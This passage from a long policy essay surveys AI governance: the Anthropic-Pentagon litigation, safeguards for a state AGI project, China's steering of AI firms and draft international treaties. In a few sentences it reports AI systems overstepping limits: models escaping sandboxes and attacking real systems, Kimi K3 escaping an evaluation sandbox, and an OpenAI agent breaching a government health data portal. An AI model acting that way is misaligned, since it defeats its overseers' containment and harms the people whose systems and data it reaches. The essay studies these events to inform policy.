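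The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

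The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

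Supporters of state ownership can cite the dispute as evidence that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Owning the laboratory would remove that veto, but it would also remove the only party that refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance. This is one reason critics fear that a state project would concentrate too much power.

### How to make a state project safer

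Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable. She asks what would make one less dangerous, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her starting point is that the leaders should keep checking whether they can control systems more intelligent than people, stay free to abandon the race if they cannot, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She then recommends seven features:

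1. Technical staff would send risk reports to the project's leaders, its auditors and its risk monitors, with protected channels for emergencies and dissent.
2. Pause rules would set limits at which work must stop. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage of development would need a positive case that it was safe.
3. A board of technical experts would have legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or reject key decisions such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions.
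4. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as stolen model weights, military threats or an internal attempt to seize power.
6. A verification programme would develop ways to check compliance with a possible international agreement, including controls built into chips.
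7. A plan for automated research would limit the authority of AI systems that did the project's own work, with more oversight as they sped it up. It would also set out how to use them for safety research.

The reporting system is the most detailed part. Staff would report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report each time effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, company frameworks used a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these factors would produce six, three and two reports respectively. An ability should trigger a report well before it becomes dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

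For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. It began operating in 1959 and, in its first year, cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster channel would have been useful at OpenAI in 2026, where staff noticed warning signs weeks before the leaders understood them. But speed does little good if the leaders do not want to stop. The board is therefore the most important of the seven features, because without it a president who had started the project to win a race could overrule every warning.

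Most of these safeguards would work just as well in a private company under a licensing law. Taking control would not automatically give the government these safeguards, and it might find them harder to keep, because the official who enforced a pause would work for the same state that wanted the results.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has owned a whole field of technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned nearly all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Contractors ran its sites, including General Electric at the Hanford plutonium works and the University of California at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A state AI project could similarly own the models and data centres while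 paying existing companies to do the research.

Congress loosened this monopoly in 1954 because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry. Private firms could now own and operate reactors under a licence from the commission, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The commission now had to promote nuclear power and also decide whether reactors were safe. Critics came to see the two jobs as incompatible, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A state that owned AI laboratories and also judged the safety of their models would have the same conflict.

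The comparison fails in other ways too. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic industry, because it had built it, so it had no large private companies to compensate. Nuclear power had no customers yet, so a state monopoly disrupted hardly any existing business. AI companies, by contrast, have private shareholders and a great many users.

AI models also differ from fissile material, which is scarce, hard to make and impossible to duplicate, so inspectors can count it. A model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and researchers have published many of the methods for making one. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical and difficult to manufacture, but people all over the world also use them for many harmless purposes. State ownership did not keep even the bomb secret. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies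 who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants AGI development to stay with companies that people all over the world can own. Under his model of open global investment, one or more companies sell shares widely, including to foreign governments. The host government sets safety rules and can block a product or stop development, but it promises not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

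Ownership and control need not go together. In one of Bostrom's examples, all shares earn a profit, but each carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes, and founders and other key parties might receive the 1,000-vote shares. A cap might also limit any one country's holdings to, say, 20%.

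Bostrom prefers his model to a Manhattan Project partly because it relies on property and company law, which courts have long tested. It needs less public money, and it leaves power divided between a company and a government that can each restrain the other. Foreign investors would also have a reason to want the American project to succeed. He does not expect China to give up its own programme in exchange for shares, but thinks it might race a little less urgently. He prefers his model to a laboratory run jointly by many countries for similar reasons.

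Bostrom also argues that ownership through shares is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so a national project owned equally by all Americans would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

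The difference is small, and both figures are close to the maximum. The comparison is also very different for Americans. Those with no savings would have a vote in a national project but no shares in the companies Bostrom describes. Bostrom replies that governments would tax the companies' profits, and that charities and public funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

Bostrom's larger problem is making investors believe the government's promise. He suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and a shared off switch. For the switch, each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and American data centres would keep running only while at least *N* of the messages arrived. With nine countries and *N* set at four, any six could shut down the data centres by withholding their messages. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to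 this for technology the military depended on.

Without such devices, the promise is only as reliable as the government that makes it. Bostrom wants that government to keep the power to halt development for safety reasons, and a government with that power can destroy most of a company's value without nationalizing it. He also expects very fast progress would require officials to work closely with the companies, possibly to the point of soft nationalization. Anthropic's share sale in November moved the industry closer to his model by letting ordinary investors own part of a leading developer, though the company's own government had designated it a supply-chain risk eight months earlier.

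## How China's government steers its AI companies

China's leading AI models are built by companies the state does not own, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering", in which officials have so many ways to influence a company that they have little need to seize it. China still had no national AI law in early November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), so these powers come from separate plans, regulations and technical standards. The strictest rules govern what content models may give the Chinese public and who abroad may have the technology. Rules about frontier research are newer and much vaguer.

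### Plans, money and computing power

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets targets for the whole economy. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, deals with supply, and according to The Cairo Review it covers government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power and evaluation of models. Ministries, local governments and state-owned enterprises turn the plans into contracts and projects. Companies that want the business have to build what these customers are buying, although neither document specifies what a particular company must train.

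The state also invests directly. In October, the industry ministry reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had put money into a batch of projects, according to Caixin. The agency in charge of the largest state-owned enterprises is pressing them to build more computing capacity, which AI companies can then rent. Beijing may also be influencing which chips companies buy. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports Donald Trump's claim that Beijing has largely refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". If he is right, the government is accepting slower research so that its companies can eventually do without foreign chips.

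Chinese AI companies also get computing power from suppliers other than the state. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad that have advanced Nvidia chips, an analyst told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such data centres from serving Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the gap between major releases from about six months to more than a year. For companies that rely this heavily on overseas computing power, US rules may limit large training runs more than any Chinese rule does.

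### Filing and review of public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which AI services may reach the public. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company must file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The company assesses its own model and sends the results to the local CAC office. It files the underlying algorithm separately, a process that Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls "dual filing". An app that connects to a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

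Much of the assessment concerns content. The official test requirements, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), include guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, and a security check of the hardware and software behind the model. According to a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, as well as 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. To pass, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

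Scholars disagree about whether China's registration rules for AI amount to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two of them. Matt Sheehan found that regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied the model was safe, which made registration work like a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Both could be right if officials examine new models closely but let simpler services through.

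Approvals are common. The CAC had accepted 796 filings by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 by the end of June, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. That is an average of 48 a month, though the totals do not show how many companies gave up or had to change their models first. If a company skips the process, the CAC can take down its service, and app stores must check for compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers.

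These rules do not cover frontier research. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company would therefore not have to file an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Staff, investment and exports

The state also controls where some researchers may travel. In May, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies now needed official approval to go abroad. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times' version of the report, officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank. 吳 (2026) reports in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that by late September some executives' spouses and children needed approval even for short trips.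 State Council rules in force since 15 September let the authorities block the departure of anyone who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

China's government also limits foreign investment in AI companies, and these limits can apply even to companies that have moved their headquarters abroad. Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

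Exports are where China has come closest to defining a frontier model in law. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts 6 that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The second group includes the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

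- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The first figure is the same as the compute threshold in California and New York. Unlike a fixed number, the ranking test keeps up with progress, but a company's model could need a licence one month and not the next.

The bans and licences were still in draft in late November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies had taken effect immediately. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by late October, according to a state-media account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

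### From training to release

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou trains a chatbot model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then wants to offer it at home and abroad.

| Stage | What the state can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and fundraising | Refuse key staff permission to travel; block a foreign takeover | Several government agencies |
| Finding chips | Supply state computing power; discourage foreign chips | Planners, ministries and state-owned enterprises |
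| Choosing data | Restrict later exports if the data are sensitive (draft) | Commerce and science ministries |
| Training and internal deployment | Apply pressure informally; no known permit requirement | No designated licensing authority |
| Launch in China | Delay the filing or ask for changes | CAC |
| Operation | Order the service offline | CAC, with help from app stores |
| Release abroad | Require registration now and a licence under the draft | Commerce ministry |

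The draft data rule would affect training indirectly, by requiring an export licence for models trained on "important data", a legal category for sensitive information, even if the data never left China. One exception applies when important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets further safety conditions. For a model trained on 20 trillion words, the limit would be 20 billion words if officials measured the share in words.

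Whether the company needs an export licence also depends on how it serves foreign customers. It could let them use the model on its servers in China without a licence, because they would never receive the weights. Giving a foreign customer the weights would require a licence. If the company ran the model in its own data centre abroad, it would still need permission but could get it automatically.

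Open release is also eligible for automatic permission, and the controls do not apply to technology that is already public. This helps Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are popular abroad, but it weakens the draft as a safety measure. A company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded the way it can cut off a foreign customer who uses a model on its computers.

The row for training and internal deployment is the least certain. Officials could ask a company to postpone a training run, and the company would find it hard to refuse when it also needs their help with chips, travel and filings. The public might never hear of such a request, so the lack of a written rule does not prove that companies train whatever they like.

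### Rules on loss of control and dangerous capabilities

Chinese regulators have written about losing control of AI since at least 2024. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance that September said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The 2024 test requirements for chatbots also told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or modify itself, but most of the 31 risks companies had to test for concerned content.

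The first more specific rules cover AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, as OpenAI's had done in July.

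On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The standards could cover training and internal deployment, which the filing rules leave out. So far, no Chinese rule is known to require a permit for a training run, specify a capability at which training must stop, or restrict the use of one model to build the next. China has also not proposed embedded evaluators, though companies may hire outside assessors.

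The October export draft is more precise about dangerous capabilities. It would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks, because defenders also use it. The draft covers only exports, so it would not stop a company from developing the same technology for use inside China.

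The draft may have changed what companies release even before becoming law. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. But the companies had other reasons for caution. American developers had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

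### Why officials prefer steering

The commerce ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from hostile groups without stopping ordinary trade and research. In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it argues that precise thresholds make it clear to companies whether the controls apply to them, and promises to remove outdated technologies from the export control list. The NDRC also plans transition periods and trial schemes in which companies can test products under lighter rules. A draft on training data, described in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), would let a company cite its reasonable precautions as grounds for reduced liability.

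This reflects the official view that AI is powerful but governable. President Xi Jinping said in July that it should "always remain under human control". Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they describe and rank them. Chinese officials and state media are openly suspicious of American calls to pace AI development. A *China Daily* editorial, quoted in CNA's version of the Reuters report, called the appeals from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

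The Cairo Review adds a practical reason for leaving the companies in private hands. Beijing can order a laboratory to cooperate but can't force its researchers to have good ideas, and they might leave if the state took over, as researchers might in the United States.

### Costs and company independence

Travel controls could also drive AI engineers away. Bloomberg warned that the curbs might make it harder for companies to recruit, and that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they became important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, joked to Information Age that returning to China might now be a "one way" journey. These predictions are plausible, but neither report gives figures for how many people have left or declined a job.

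Companies still have considerable room to follow their own plans. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in its own design. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Chinese developers also have some of the same safety problems as American ones. In August, for example, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

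Chinese AI companies' use of foreign data centres may be the clearest sign of their independence, but it may not last. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might tighten its control if leading laboratories relied on computing power abroad in ways it found unacceptable, probably starting with stricter licensing, a larger role for the Party inside companies and control over who gets computing power. The new American restrictions could also increase Beijing's control without any decision by Beijing, because companies that lose their data centres abroad have to look for chips at home, where the Chinese government has much more say over who gets them.

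## The case for an international agreement on AI research

Neither the United States nor China has a law that limits the size of the models companies may train. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, a laboratory in Hangzhou could still lawfully train a model that a laboratory in California had to abandon. Supporters of an international agreement conclude that national limits cannot prevent the worst dangers unless rival states accept them too.

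Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a similar estimate of the American lead over China, about seven months. These estimates measure the time others would need to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer they would take to reach superintelligence.

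The argument for an international agreement applies only to harm that crosses borders. A country can protect its citizens from police face recognition by banning it, whatever its neighbours do, but a domestic ban does not protect them if a system built abroad escapes human control. Small accidents have already crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

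### What the Scher draft would limit

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 has fifteen articles. Under Article I, each state promises not to build superintelligence, let anyone else build it on its territory, or permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is as hard to test for as the similar one in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the later articles limit things inspectors can count, starting with training compute.

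Article IV sets these limits:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first disclose its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training is forbidden above 10^23.

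The ceiling is about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's frontier models, and a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. The ban would even have applied to DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models. The company that wanted to fine-tune its model to read contracts, using 10^22 operations, would be exactly at the limit above which it would need approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the thresholds low to leave a margin for error, and they call them guesses.

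Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility and on an international register. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, but small clusters would have to move into larger, monitored data centres. The limit of 16 follows from how long a cluster would need to complete a forbidden run:

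| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The times are calculated for chips running at half their top speed. The registration targets come from an appendix and conflict with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. The appendix's targets are probably more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

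New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Article VI would require a factory to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not monitor it, and Article VII would require chips to stay switched off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

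### Limits on research

Like any compute threshold, the cap would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 operations would match one of today's 10^27-operation models in a little over six years. A single discovery can also speed this up. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

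Article VIII would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

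Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but that would be difficult. A better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, and factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips.

### Who decides, and what happens to outsiders

Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council runs the registers and inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council agrees. Other countries may join the agreement and speak at some council meetings, but they cannot vote unless the council admits them as members.

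Under Article X, a country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its spies, on Article XII, and on whistleblowers, whom the agreement protects.

Article XII lets any member state take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition. These could include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would have to announce its purpose and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so neither of its first two members could be censured without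 its consent. The draft classes such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and many lawyers reject strikes against a threat that is not yet imminent. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might retaliate with force.

Outsiders would also lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

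The draft lists its own costs: lost benefits from better AI, losses to industry, the risk that inspections leak secrets, some danger of authoritarian misuse, and the end of the American lead. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, so they sketch a path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips and study verification.
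2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment and on the other problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. The world builds superintelligence once it has solved those problems.

They present this as one possible route rather than a recommendation. Its advantage is that the early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. But developers could keep improving their models throughout the first three stages, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

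### What it would be for, and when it should end

States might sign for different reasons, such as fear of losing control of AI, an engineered pandemic, mass unemployment or a rival's military advantage. Finke points out that they would have to agree on the reason to agree on when to lift the limits. A government that joined to protect jobs would see little reason to lift them just because researchers had learned to control the models.

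Existing treaties offer little help. Finke surveys arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds none that specifies what success would look like. They mostly say how a dissatisfied state may leave. For AI, Finke imagines a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China raise step by step as they meet certain conditions, and grades the candidates:

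| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Does it track the real risk? | Can everyone verify it? | Does it preserve sovereignty? | Is there a precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
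| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

These grades are judgements. Progress in preparedness comes closest to the agreement's purpose, but it is hard to define. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten questions. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Raising a treaty's cap after the first result would have been premature. A record free of incidents is also an unreliable criterion, because a government that wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

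Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for safe further development until later. Limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked them out. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest lifting the limits once alignment research has had years of success, experts agree that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project are in place. Under their draft, the limits stay unless both the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country could keep them in force after the danger had passed. Under Finke's design, the limits end unless the parties agree to keep them, so a state that expected to win a renewed race could end them by refusing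 to agree.

They also disagree about how easily a state should be able to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that a member can respond when an outsider starts building a frontier data centre. The fastest construction of one so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, and a departing state would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. These terms would make a sudden race less likely, but a great power might never sign a treaty that included them. If it did sign and later wanted to leave, nobody could easily force it to comply.

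### Building together

States could build advanced AI jointly instead of forbidding it. They could organise the work like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or like Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

CERN owns its particle accelerators. Its member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on its council, so Germany pays far more than Slovakia and has the same vote. Intelsat worked more like a company. Its members, mostly national telephone operators, owned shares in the satellites roughly in proportion to how much they used them, and votes on its board depended on those shares. The American member, Comsat, started with about 61%, but it could not decide important matters alone, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40% of the board's votes.

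| | Joint laboratory, as at CERN | Shared venture, as at Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| What it would own | Data centres and models, as a public body | Data centres and models, on behalf of its shareholders |
| Who would vote | Every member state, equally | Investors, in proportion to their shares |
| Who would benefit | All members, and others if it published its work | Mainly investors, through access and profits |

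Equal votes would make the laboratory more legitimate in small countries but less attractive to the United States, which would contribute most of the chips and expertise. Weighted votes suit the strongest state better because they give it more control, but that control discourages its rivals. The Soviet Union, for example, stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik.

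CERN's openness would also be a problem for an AI laboratory. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. If an AI laboratory followed the same publication rule and released the weights of a dangerous model, anyone could obtain it.

Neither organisation prevented others from doing similar work. A joint AI laboratory would therefore end the race only if its members also closed or restricted their own laboratories. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that one secure international laboratory be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. The members would need much of the Scher draft's inspection system to enforce that monopoly.

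A single global project would be free to slow down, which is also the main attraction of a national one. But Finke warns that a global project would require cooperation that may be unprecedented, and that it might become more powerful than some of the states that created it. Scher and colleagues object that combining the laboratories would not make superintelligence safe, because an international body does not know how to align it either. They want a global project only as part of the process of ending a halt.

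### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. In March 1946, the US State Department published a report by a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, a public administrator. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, shaped much of the report.

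The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone would fail. The same uranium mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium supplies and own the plants that made fissile material. The authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives so that nobody overtook it. Countries could still run safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. An inspector who found a national plant making fissile material would then not need to prove bad intentions, because the plant itself would break the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

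President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch added a guarantee that violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working.

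Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls alongside or afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto, since the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the United Nations. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, and under Gromyko's proposal the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check for such a program.

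On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect. Perhaps no wording could have saved the plan, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb and many American politicians did not want to give theirs up.

The Scher draft avoids some of these problems. Nobody has superintelligence, so neither side has to disarm first, and both would register their largest data centres on the same day. The draft also gives the United States and China the veto that the Soviet Union demanded. This makes them more likely to sign, but it leaves the coalition without a reliable way to inspect or punish the two states most able to break the agreement. The order of concessions is also still a problem. China would have to admit foreign inspectors before it could be sure of American restraint,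 and the United States would be giving up its current lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese state radio, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, called the talks constructive and said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

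During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for calming serious AI incidents and, separately, a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel. The announcement also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

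The two governments described the talks differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use its term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Both governments mentioned the dialogue, but most of what is known about the channel's purpose comes from the U.S. government.

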